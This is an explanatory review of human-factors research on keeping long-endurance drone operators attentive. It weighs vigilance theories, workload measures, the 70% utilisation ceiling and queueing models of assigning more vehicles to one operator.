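# Deliberately raising task load to keep drone operators engaged

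## What underload is and how added task load is supposed to help

Long-endurance drones mostly fly themselves. Their operators set a route or search area, then watch the screens and wait, often for hours, and their attention tends to drift. One proposed remedy is to raise the operators' task load on purpose by assigning more vehicles, adding a second task, inserting artificial targets or sounding timed alerts. The hope is that busier operators will pay more attention. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why attention fails during long watches, which psychologists have debated since the 1940s.

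### Watching and waiting

The MQ-1 Predator, an armed surveillance drone that US Air Force crews in Nevada flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, is a fair example of drone work. A pilot is responsible for the aircraft and a sensor operator for its cameras. In 2012 MIT News described shifts of up to 12 hours in which operators mostly watched while automation kept the aircraft running. Mary Cummings, an MIT engineer who studies boredom in drone operators, gave the example of keeping a drone over a house and waiting for somebody to go in or come out.

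Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, followed 28 Predator crew members during real missions, on shifts of about eight and a half hours. Two-thirds of the crew members, and 92% of the pilots among them, rated their boredom as moderate or worse. On a ten-minute reaction-time test, responses were 10.9% slower after a shift than before it. Boredom may not explain this slowing, because people with higher boredom scores were slower both before and after the shift, and the scores did not predict how much anyone slowed. More than half of the sample also showed signs of a sleep disorder caused by shift work, and adding task load does not make up for lost sleep.

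Rest breaks, the obvious alternative to adding load, require somebody else to take over the aircraft. Thompson and colleagues point to several military drone mishaps that happened during a handover or as a result of one. They also cite a study of air traffic controllers in which nearly half of the errors occurred within the first 30 minutes after a controller took over a position. Much of the appeal of adding load is that, if it kept the same operator alert, it would avoid the risk of a handover.

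### Load, effort and attention

A drone operator might watch a house through the aircraft's camera for four hours while the autopilot holds the orbit. This is *supervisory control*, in which the operator sets goals for an automated vehicle, watches it and steps in when needed, whereas a pilot flying by hand steers continuously. *Task load* means the external demands on the operator, such as the number of vehicles or of events per hour, which can be counted without asking the operator. *Workload* is the mental effort those demands require of a particular operator. If three people leave the house in an hour, the task load is the same for a novice and a veteran, but the novice probably works harder.

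*Engagement* is how much of the operator's attention and effort goes to the task, and researchers judge it from behaviour, self-report or physiology. An operator answering messages on a phone may be busy but is not engaged in watching the house. *Underload* is a state in which demands are so low that attention and readiness suffer. A quiet hour has low task load, but it becomes underload only if the operator would now miss the man at the door or react late.

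In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) created such quiet conditions with a four-hour simulation of several drones that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but finished only 1% behind the best by switching back to the task at intervals. Inattention and poor performance should therefore be measured separately.

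The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection, or slowing of response, as time on a monitoring task goes on. Unlike underload, which is a state, the decrement is a trend, so it shows up only when someone compares an operator's fourth hour on watch with the first. Norman Mackworth provided the classic demonstration after the British air force asked him in 1943 to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more gently afterwards, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite a 2005 drone study by Gunn and colleagues that also found a decrement.

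A common measure in drone research is *utilisation*, the share of available time that the operator spends performing tasks, not counting passive watching. A vehicle that needs one minute of attention every 20 minutes adds 5 percentage points, so an operator who was busy 10% of the time would now be busy 15% of the time, assuming the tasks do not overlap. Utilisation does not measure what the operator does in the other 85%, so it is the same for an operator who watches the feed throughout and one who reads a novel between tasks.

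### Hits, misses and false alarms

When an operator searches a video feed for armed people, reporting a weapon that is there is a hit, and overlooking it is a miss. Reporting a weapon that is not there is a false alarm, and rightly reporting nothing is a correct rejection. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why researchers cannot rely on the hit rate alone. In signal detection theory, the evidence for a target varies from image to image but is higher on average when a target is present. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the *response criterion* and written c. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the observer tells targets from non-targets, measured as the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for each.

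Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. If z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A positive c means a strict observer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator's hit rate drops from 84% to 69% during a watch:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
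| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Either change causes the operator to miss the same number of targets. An operator with a stricter criterion sees as well as before but is more reluctant to report, whereas one with lower sensitivity has more trouble telling armed people from unarmed people.

On real watches, a stricter criterion is seldom easy to tell from lost sensitivity, because observers raise so few false alarms to begin with that the rate has almost no room to fall. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace how opinion on this has shifted back and forth. Reviews in the 1970s attributed the decrement mainly to a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a substantial average loss of sensitivity (effect size 0.71). Newer methods also count lapses,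 moments when the observer fails to respond however clear the signal. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset this way, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues (2026) again reported changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

This is mildly encouraging for adding task load. An extra event might interrupt a lapse in attention, and an operator who has become reluctant to report targets because they are so rare might report them more readily if they became more common. Neither change would help an operator who can no longer tell a rifle from a shovel.

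### Too little to do, or too much

Underload accounts hold that monitoring demands too little of operators. In the oldest version, monotony lowers arousal, the body's general readiness to react. In the mindlessness account, which Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997, repetition turns the task into a routine that people carry out without attending to it. Mind-wandering accounts add that people attend to their own thoughts instead. On any of these views, extra tasks should help because they provide stimulation, break up the routine or leave less attention for daydreaming.

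Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, lists the support for the arousal explanation. Lower physiological arousal went with poorer detection, stimulants and loud noise reduced the decrement, and people performed better under threat of electric shock. One finding counts against this explanation: newly trained operators declined more than experienced ones, although the novices seemed more aroused. For the mind-wandering explanation, Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which people reported more off-task states as a watch went on, and other experiments in which performance improved once the task became more varied or engaging. They also cite Ariga and Lleras (2011), who found better performance with two tasks than with a less demanding one. However, that paper's title attributes the benefit to brief mental "breaks", so the heavier load may not have caused it.

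Overload accounts, by contrast, hold that watching for a rare event drains attentional resources, because the watcher must decide again and again that nothing has happened, with no pause to recover. Extra tasks should then hurt performance, because they draw on the same limited resources. Hemmerich and colleagues cite three studies in which heavier demands produced a steeper decrement, and one in which sleep loss made it worse. The kind of demand may also matter. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people had to remember spatial information than when they had to remember non-spatial information. That would be a reason to avoid extra tasks that involve maps and positions, which drone operators already have to track, although a later study of memory load found no effect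 on the decrement.

The best-known argument for overload is Grier, Warm and colleagues' *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. A picture of an electronic part flashed up every three seconds, and one in 20 showed a damaged part. Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for every good part and held back for the damaged ones, a version Robertson's group had designed to make responding automatic. If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, this second version should have felt easier.

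It did not. On the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores perceived workload from 0 to 100, the two groups gave almost identical ratings at the upper end of the scale, far above those of students who had only sorted cards. Both groups finished distressed, low in engagement, and more worried about their own performance than before they started. Detection fell in both groups. Grier and colleagues concluded that monitoring takes sustained effort, which fits depletion better than mindlessness.

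The result counts against the view that watchers simply stop trying. It is weaker evidence that a resource ran out, which workload ratings cannot show. High ratings might equally reflect the strain of sticking with a dull task. Only 16 students in each group filled in the workload questionnaire, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the card sorters worked for four minutes rather than 50. Twenty pictures a minute is also far busier than a view of a house, so the finding applies poorly to a drone that needs input every 20 minutes. The study does bear on added load in one way, because detection rates fell less over time among students who had to respond to nearly every picture. However, those students wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, against 3.0% in the other group.

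Warm, one of the paper's co-authors, had gone further in a 1996 chapter with Dember and Hancock, writing that "under load is a myth". They were responding to designers' original reason for introducing false signals, which Gawron notes was to stimulate underloaded operators.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now defend the depletion or mindlessness account in its pure form. Depletion does not easily explain how quickly people recover. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call in the middle of a watch could reduce or remove the decrement, though a call provides little rest. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) raise this objection and argue that mindlessness does not explain why people also decline on complex, engaging tasks. They think perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone, and would rather design systems around this limit than train people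 to overcome it.

Two newer accounts explain lapses without assuming that attention gets used up. Under the resource-control account, the amount of attention stays constant, but the control that holds it on the task weakens and the mind goes back to wandering. Under the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be doing, without necessarily noticing that they do so. An added task may therefore draw attention away from the main one. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, say the sign of opportunity cost is that one task improves while the other gets worse. Their 123 participants detected targets while steering in a driving simulator, and the results partly fitted overload, underload and opportunity cost.

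Recent experiments tend to support a motivational explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an 18-minute experiment in which measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Neither interest nor feedback refills a store of attention, so simple depletion cannot fully explain the decline, although feedback did not eliminate it.

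Peter Hancock had earlier objected that the decrement is largely a product of laboratories that impose dull watches on people with nothing at stake. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that it also appears in automated driving and military surveillance, though they concede that one study of mammogram readers found no loss of sensitivity over time. Hemmerich and colleagues, Klein and Feltmate, and Lupiáñez and colleagues all doubt that a single theory will explain all the evidence. Klein and Feltmate expect several mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that change with the situation. If so, nobody can predict from theory alone whether an added task will help. It could re-engage an operator whose mind has wandered but harm one who is already straining to see, which is why some theorists put underload and overload at opposite ends of one curve.

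### Four ways of adding load

Assigning more vehicles to one operator raises utilisation by adding real work, which shortens idle stretches. A *secondary task*, done alongside the monitoring, is meant to keep the operator alert when the vehicles need no attention. *Synthetic events* are artificial targets, vehicles or faults shown on the operator's display. They raise the *event rate* (the number of events per unit of time that the operator must inspect or respond to), and artificial targets usually also raise the *prevalence* (the share of inspected items that contain a target). This is meant to keep the operator searching and willing to report. Timed alerts add very little work and are meant to draw attention back to the display before a lapse grows long.

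## Is there a best level of workload, and how would one set it?

Anyone who adds vehicles, tasks or alerts has to decide how many. The usual guide is an inverted U, with performance best at a moderate workload and poor when workload is very low or very high. If the curve held for drone crews, a designer could find the peak and keep each operator near it. There is decent evidence from multi-vehicle control that performance suffers when workload is very high, but much less that it suffers when workload is very low, which is what would justify giving a bored operator more to do.

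### Measuring load

Many multi-vehicle studies measure workload by utilisation, because software can calculate it from a log of the operator's actions without interrupting them. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, for example, counted operators as busy whenever they had a window open for planning, searching, identifying a target or approving a missile launch, and whenever they were reading or answering a chat message.

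An average utilisation figure leaves out time spent watching, and it also hides when the work happens. Lee, Kolling and Lewis note in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (2011) that an operator can reach 70% utilisation over 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for six, or by working for seven and resting for three, twice over. On a four-hour watch, 10% utilisation could mean 24 minutes of continuous work followed by more than three and a half hours with nothing to do.

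Event rate is useful because a designer can set it beforehand. Rates in drone experiments vary widely. Hart's operators received a planning prompt every 10 to 30 minutes, those of Wohleber et al. handled about two tasks a minute, and Army researchers have compared 4 events a minute with 19. But event rate treats all events alike. Utilisation is roughly the event rate multiplied by the average time per event, so two events a minute keep an operator busy 10% of the time if each takes three seconds and 33% of the time if each takes ten. Neither measure accounts for how hard the operator has to think.

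Grier and colleagues gave their inspectors the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. These ratings can reflect the effort of watching. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone and report approaching hazards, without steering either. Participants rated the drone as significantly more work. Hazards could approach it from 14 positions at three altitudes, compared with eight positions around the ground vehicle, so participants had a larger area to search while doing the same task.

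But people usually fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so a single score covers both three dull hours and a frantic five minutes. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) also includes emotional as well as cognitive processes in mental workload. A dull watch can be very frustrating, so a designer who sees high scores may not know whether to remove work or add it.

Operators' ratings of their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on, overlap with workload ratings, so they provide only a partly separate check. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of control-room operators' ratings on a common awareness questionnaire. The questionnaire's items on the demands of the situation, and on the attention available to meet them, measured largely the same thing as the NASA-TLX workload items on mental demand, time pressure and effort.

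Researchers use performance on a secondary task to estimate an operator's spare capacity. They tell the operator to put the drones first and respond to, say, a tone whenever possible, and they treat slow or missing responses as a sign of little spare capacity. This works better at high load than at low load, where the operator may miss a tone because of drowsiness. Responding to the tones also adds work, which changes the spare capacity researchers are trying to measure. Hart describes a 28-minute sonar experiment that tracked alertness through people's responses to irrelevant tones, which sounded every two to four seconds. That suited sonar listeners who were already hearing about ten targets a minute, but the same tones would raise the workload on a quiet drone watch so much that it would no longer be quiet.

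A designer therefore needs to record utilisation, workload ratings, where operators look, and the result the mission depends on, such as how many people at the door the operator misses.

### From mice to drone crews

In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one by giving them an electric shock whenever they chose the black one. They varied the strength of the shock and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with an intermediate shock, and the best shock was weaker for the hardest version. Only a few mice received each level of shock.

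The 1908 experiments did not concern workload. Psychologists later treated the strength of the shock as a level of arousal and, as Hart notes, others then replaced arousal with workload. Each substitution needs its own evidence. Arousal can be high when workload is low, since an operator who expects a missile launch at any moment may have a racing pulse but nothing to do. Learning which box to avoid also differs from watching for something one already knows how to recognise. The 1908 results therefore provide almost no support for claims about drone crews. If anything in them carries over, it is that the optimum depends on the difficulty of the task, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

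Hart also reports objections to the curve itself. Critics say it predicts little, is unclear and treats workload or arousal as a single thing. The failure to predict is the most serious problem for a designer. Unless somebody locates the peak beforehand, any result fits the curve, because the operator can be placed to the left of the peak if extra work helps and to the right if it hurts.

Peter Hancock and Joel Warm offered a more careful version in 1989. In their model, people adapt to the stress of a task, which keeps their performance steady across a wide middle range. As demands move towards either extreme, comfort suffers first, then performance, and finally the body's stability. The curve therefore has a plateau at the top, with no single best level, and complaints of discomfort could serve as an early warning. But the model does not give the edges of the plateau in events per hour,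 so a designer cannot use it to tell where a particular crew stands. It may not even be clear which edge is closer. Warm later came to see underload as a myth, and on that view someone straining to spot rare targets is near the overloaded edge, where an extra task would do harm.

Mark Young and Neville Stanton offered an explanation in 2002 for why performance drops at low workload, which they called the theory of malleable attentional resources. They proposed that attentional capacity, which many theories treat as fixed, shrinks to fit an easy task, so an operator who has had little to do cannot respond fully when the automation suddenly fails. They tested the idea in a driving simulator by automating speed, steering or both, and gave drivers a secondary task to work on when they had time to spare. As automation took over more of the driving, drivers gave fewer correct answers on the secondary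 task per second spent looking at it.

That is consistent with a smaller capacity, but drivers with plenty of time may have just stopped hurrying. Showing that capacity had shrunk would require drivers who tried their hardest and still fell short. Findings from drivers in a simulator may also not apply to a drone operator in the fourth hour of a watch.

Hart used the theory to explain slow reactions in a quiet drone simulation. But participants whose missions required more work were slower to respond to search prompts and chat messages (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). If low demand had shrunk participants' capacity, those with the least required work should have been slowest. The test is weak because the groups' required utilisation differed by only about one percentage point, and people who take longer over each task raise their own utilisation.

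Engineers have nevertheless built the curve into control systems. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016), which models drone operators who may ignore requests when overworked, describes the 1908 law as quantifying the trade-off between performance and workload. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) contains a rule for how long an operator should rest. When utilisation u passes a threshold, the software suggests an idle period of τ × log(u/u_opt), where u_opt is the best utilisation and τ is a constant for how quickly utilisation falls during rest. With invented values of ten minutes for τ, 80% for u and 60% for u_opt, the operator would rest for about 2.9 minutes. The formula depends on an accurate value of u_opt, and it does not help an operator whose utilisation is below that value.

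### The 70% ceiling

The best-known limit in this field is about 70% utilisation. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1978 air traffic control simulation by Schmidt, in which the average delay to tasks rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) also proposed a 70% threshold, after testing 42 US Navy personnel who redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The figure appeared again in a 2010 study by Cummings and others of operators who controlled several drones with the help of planning software.

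The agreement is encouraging, but two of the three studies share an author. In an experiment with three load levels, it is also easier to detect a drop in performance at the highest level than to find the load at which the drop began.

Delays grow at high workload partly because a request that arrives while the operator is busy has to wait. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, the average wait is u/(1−u) times the length of an average task, where u is utilisation, the fraction of time the operator is busy. The wait is one task-length at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%. Delays would therefore rise steeply even if the operator never tired, and the model has no threshold at 70%.

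Operators also add delays when they are slow to switch attention to a vehicle that is waiting for them. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) measured these delays in a simulation with 74 participants supervising a mix of unmanned vehicles, and found that they were longer at high utilisation. Adding this relationship to a computer model of the operator made the model reproduce the data more accurately and make better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. This is good evidence that high utilisation harms performance in supervising unmanned vehicles, but it does not single out 70%.

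Lee and colleagues' own experiment also points to a gradual decline. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, in bouts of one to four minutes separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. Lee and colleagues recalculated utilisation throughout each bout, starting from the preceding break, so that it climbed from as little as 33% to 90%. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from about 28% at the lowest utilisation to 36% at the highest, with no sudden increase at 70%. High utilisation in one bout did not raise errors in the next.

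One limitation is that utilisation in this design also tracks the time since the last break. The students worked without pause during each bout and averaged 90% utilisation over each full cycle of break and work, so they never experienced a slow shift. We can learn little from their results about a crew that is busy for a third of the day. The results do suggest starting to worry at 70%, since errors had been rising well before that point.

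The ceiling should probably be lower for surveillance. Air traffic and missile tasks mostly arrive as requests that the display can highlight, but it may not highlight a man leaving a house. At 70% utilisation, an operator has only 18 minutes in each hour to watch the feed. None of these experiments measured how much lower the ceiling should be when watching is the main job.

A ceiling on utilisation also does not translate into a fixed number of vehicles. Sixteen missiles were too many in the Navy experiment, yet *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. That person's measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload, so the result does not support assigning that many, but it shows how much the number a person can supervise depends on what the automation handles alone.

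### The search for a floor

Hart set out to test the low-workload side of the curve. Thirty participants provided usable data. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, searching for hidden targets, tracking them and approving strikes on hostile ones. To keep the workload low, Hart ran the vehicles at a tenth of the speed used in an earlier experiment and included only four targets, with a new one becoming detectable each hour. The automation prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

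| Interval between prompts | Utilisation Hart aimed for | Utilisation the mission required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 2.4% |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 1.7% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 1.6% |

The required work was far lower than planned. Total utilisation averaged 11.4% and did not differ between the groups, because operators created extra work for themselves. Hart's three schedules therefore produced, in effect, only one level of load. The 2013 paper by Cummings and colleagues appears to report the same experiment, so its 10-, 20- and 30-minute intervals are not a second test and provide very little evidence about which level of load is best.

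Hart correctly writes at one point that the design "neither confirmed nor disconfirmed" the low end of the curve, but the thesis goes too far in concluding that the curve does not hold at low workload.

The bolder conclusion rests on a comparison with the earlier experiment, in which people used the same simulator at 30% to 70% utilisation. The low-load experiment produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of its participants destroyed every available hostile target, which nobody did at moderate load. But five destroyed none, whereas everyone at moderate load destroyed at least one.

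These results are hard to compare because the quiet mission had two hostile targets in four hours and the busier one had five in ten minutes. An operator is much more likely to get all or none of two targets than of five, so some of the wider spread may come from the scoring. Ten minutes is also too short for anyone to become seriously bored. Still, a designer should not ignore the spread. If low load made the worst operators worse without changing the average, the average would be a poor guide for a mission in which one missed target matters.

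Differences between individuals in the quiet experiment are more informative. Busier participants found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles spent less time tracking them. Hart's regression equations predict that an operator at 15% utilisation would do better than one at 8% by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale for finding targets and 0.6 points on a two-point scale for destroying them. The busier operator's vehicles would spend about 4.5 percentage points less of the available time tracking targets.

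Hart attributes the loss to operators interfering with the automation. People had to identify targets and approve strikes, so those tasks went better when the operator was active. But the automation assigned vehicles to track targets by itself, and every intervention delayed it. Tracking did improve when operators watched attentively. Busier participants also answered the command centre's questions less accurately, though nobody was busy more than about 18% of the time.

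This does not show that imposing more work would have the same effects. More motivated participants may have both clicked more and searched better, and finding a target itself creates work. The operators also chose the extra work themselves, and it was part of the mission. An unrelated task that a designer imposes might interfere with the search without improving it.

The experiment showed no sign of a minimum workload for good performance. The eight best performers had utilisations from 7% to 17%, while the whole sample ranged from about 5% to 18%. Nobody stayed near the 2% that the mission required, so the experiment does not show what happens to an operator who does almost nothing for four hours.

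Wohleber et al. studied monotonous work that kept operators busier. In their study, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In one surveillance task, they counted green diamonds laid over an image, with the automation suggesting an answer. In the other, they checked whether the automation had marked the right tanks for attack, which meant telling enemy tanks from friendly ones of slightly different shape. Average workload ratings were about 36 out of 100, and self-reported engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations from start to finish.

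How performance changed over time depended on the task. Students' accuracy at counting diamonds varied in the first hour but was mostly back near its starting level in the second. On the tank task, students with the less reliable automation held fairly steady for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and Wohleber et al. attribute the recovery to renewed motivation. The researchers suggest that light work had slowly drained attention and that students made up for it with extra effort at the end. A simple loss of motivation earlier in the task would explain the recovery just as well.

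About two tasks a minute was therefore not enough to prevent a decline on the harder task. This doesn't show that the minimum rate needed is higher than that, because Wohleber et al. never varied the rate. They varied the reliability of the automation's advice, which was right either 60% or 87% of the time. The group with worse advice reported a higher workload (40 versus 32) and declined more on the tank task. If workload itself protected attention, that group should have declined less. But bad advice can also cause mistakes directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workload.

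Lin and colleagues had earlier run a much more demanding version of the same simulator, in which overload tended to lower accuracy and caused people to neglect surveillance tasks. Together, the two experiments hint that performance suffers when workload is either too low or too high. But there was no middle condition in which people did well throughout, and the two versions differed in more than workload.

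The kind of work may matter more than the amount. Wohleber et al. describe a 2007 follow-up to the drone study by Gunn and colleagues, in which participants who detected a threat could then destroy it with the mouse. The vigilance decrement disappeared. A pointless clicking task might produce the same utilisation without preventing the decrement.

Gao's 2016 MIT thesis, *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, presents a model of how task load, attention and performance affect one another over long quiet periods. Gao compared the model's output with data from three experiments. In a target search with unmanned vehicles, attention fell under low load. In a nuclear plant simulation, less attentive people responded worse to an accident. In a defensive tracking task, loss of attention reduced performance more when the task was hard.

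This is some of the better support for the worry about underload, because it connects inattention to what happens when something goes wrong. However, only the fall in attention was found with unmanned vehicles, while the evidence of harm to performance comes from the plant and the tracking task. Gao's three hypotheses also concern only the direction of these effects. They don't set a minimum load, and none of the experiments discussed here identifies one.

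### What a designer can defend

For work that arrives as separate requests, about 70% utilisation is a defensible provisional limit. The designer should calculate utilisation over minutes, since an average for the whole shift could hide a long spell of overload. The limit also restricts how much work to add on a quiet watch, because an emergency would add to that load. If the worst plausible emergency would take up 45% of the operator's time, routine and added work together should stay below 25%, unless the system can drop the added work at once.

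A general minimum workload, such as a rule that operators must stay above 30% utilisation, is not defensible because it would rest on little more than how the workload curve is drawn. Underload may still do harm, but a designer who claims that a particular crew needs more work needs evidence from that crew's task.

A workload band for a given task is worth looking for, provided the designer measures it. The designer should run the same operators at three or more levels of imposed load, on watches as long as the real ones, and check that their total utilisation differs between levels. Each watch should include a rare fault late on, when attention is likely to be lowest, and the analysis should cover the worst results as well as the average. Operators should not know when the watch will end, or they may rally near the end, as Wohleber et al.'s students did.

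Different operators may need different workload bands. In Hart's study, regular video gamers scored about half a point worse than the other participants at the same utilisation, on the two-point scale for destroying targets. Only about ten of the 30 participants were regular gamers, which is too few to justify choosing crews on this basis, but the difference is a reason to test a proposed setting on more than one kind of operator.

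The best range of workload may also depend on which result the designer cares about. Hart's data suggest that a busier operator is better at finding targets, while a less busy, attentive one is better at tracking them. If a mission includes both tasks, the designer has to decide how much tracking time to give up for faster detection before calling any level of load best.

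## Assigning more vehicles to one operator

One advantage of giving a bored operator more drones, rather than invented puzzles or fake targets, is that the extra work needs doing anyway. Steering a fifth drone around a storm, for example, keeps a real aircraft flying. Real work may also hold attention better, as it seemed to in the follow-up to Gunn and colleagues' drone study.

Employers would want larger fleets even if operators never got bored. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that most robots at the time needed several people each, and that reversing the ratio would cut costs and let one person do more. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist there, thinks large-scale drone delivery makes business sense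 only if one person can be responsible for many drones.

Researchers have mostly asked how many vehicles one operator can handle before performance suffers. Most of their experiments are too short to show whether an operator with too little to do would pay more attention if given more vehicles.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

The usual estimate is the *fan-out*, the number of similar vehicles that one operator can control effectively. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to understand the vehicle's situation, decide what to do and enter the command. The formula is:

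fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention every 20 minutes. After spending a minute on one drone, the operator can ignore it for 19 minutes, which is long enough to serve 19 others. The fan-out is therefore 19/1 + 1 = 20. But an operator with 20 such drones would be busy 100% of the time and would have no time to watch a video feed. The formula also assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator becomes free. A later version adds waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits half a minute, the estimate falls to 19/1.5 + 1, or about 14.

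Crandall and Cummings compared such estimates with people's performance. Twelve participants directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions, sending them into a maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining sensor data. Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight. With six or eight robots, they also left more robots in the maze when time ran out. The best team size was between four and six.

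The simple formula did not reliably find that number. Its estimate rose with the size of the team that supplied the measurements, largely because neglect time depended on how many robots each person had. People with few robots had time to keep changing the robots' goals and routes, while people with many tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its destination. Including waiting time made the estimates more consistent, but too low. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the best team size.

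This micromanaging also complicates the case for adding vehicles to relieve boredom. Hart's participants likewise created most of their own work. If extra drones mainly replace this self-made work, utilisation will rise by less than simple arithmetic would predict. Adding them could still be worthwhile, since self-made work can interfere with the automation.

### When several drones need help at once

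The table applies the simple queueing model with random arrivals, known as M/M/1, to drones that each need one minute of the operator's time in every 20. The last column assumes the operator spends all the remaining time watching video, one feed at a time, and divides it equally among the feeds.

| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait for attention | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes | Viewing time per drone per hour |
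|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.25 minutes | 0.4% | 12 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 2.3 minutes | 16% | 1.3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes | 55% | 20 seconds |

Fourteen drones bring the operator to the 70% ceiling. At that load, 70% of requests would arrive while the operator was busy with another one. About a third of the time, at least three drones would need attention at once, including the one the operator was already helping. An hourly log would show an acceptable load, even though the operator could be idle at one point in the hour and overwhelmed twenty minutes later.

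An emergency makes this worse. Suppose one drone occupies the operator completely for ten minutes. In a fleet of 14, six or seven requests from the other drones would pile up, and the operator would need more than 20 minutes to clear them because new ones would keep arriving. In a fleet of four, one or two would pile up, and the operator would catch up in about two minutes. A delay becomes an error when the request has a deadline, such as when a battery is running low or a man is about to leave a house. Operators may also make mistakes because they rush through the backlog.

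The model can exaggerate the waits in a large fleet, because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many drones are waiting. If a waiting drone makes no further requests, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes with 14 drones and 2.3 minutes with 18. Which assumption is better depends on the system. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated search drones that stop when their software is confident it has found a person, and wait for the operator to check. While stopped, a drone makes no further requests and does no searching. When the software is less confident, the drone keeps scanning around the spot, and its alert expires if the operator doesn't respond in time.

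The model can also underestimate waiting times, because real requests are not independent. Bad weather or a lost network connection can affect the whole fleet. If all 14 drones needed a minute of help at the same moment, the last would wait 13 minutes, even if average utilisation had been low.

Very reliable drones avoid the queue but do little for engagement. Suppose each one needed a minute of help only every 200 minutes. Fourteen of them would take up 7% of the operator's time, leaving 56 minutes of each hour with nothing to do except watch 14 feeds instead of one. On the overload view of vigilance, this extra watching would drain more attention, while on the underload view the extra drones would add few tasks to break up the monotony. A designer who wants busier operators should therefore estimate how often the extra vehicles will need somebody to act, because the number of vehicles is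 a poor guide to this.

### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field test held in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site. The test was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two of the system's developers took turns commanding a mixed swarm of ground robots and small drones, some of them simulated, in shifts of one to three and a half hours. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave high-level orders, such as to survey a building, and the software usually chose the vehicles and planned their routes.

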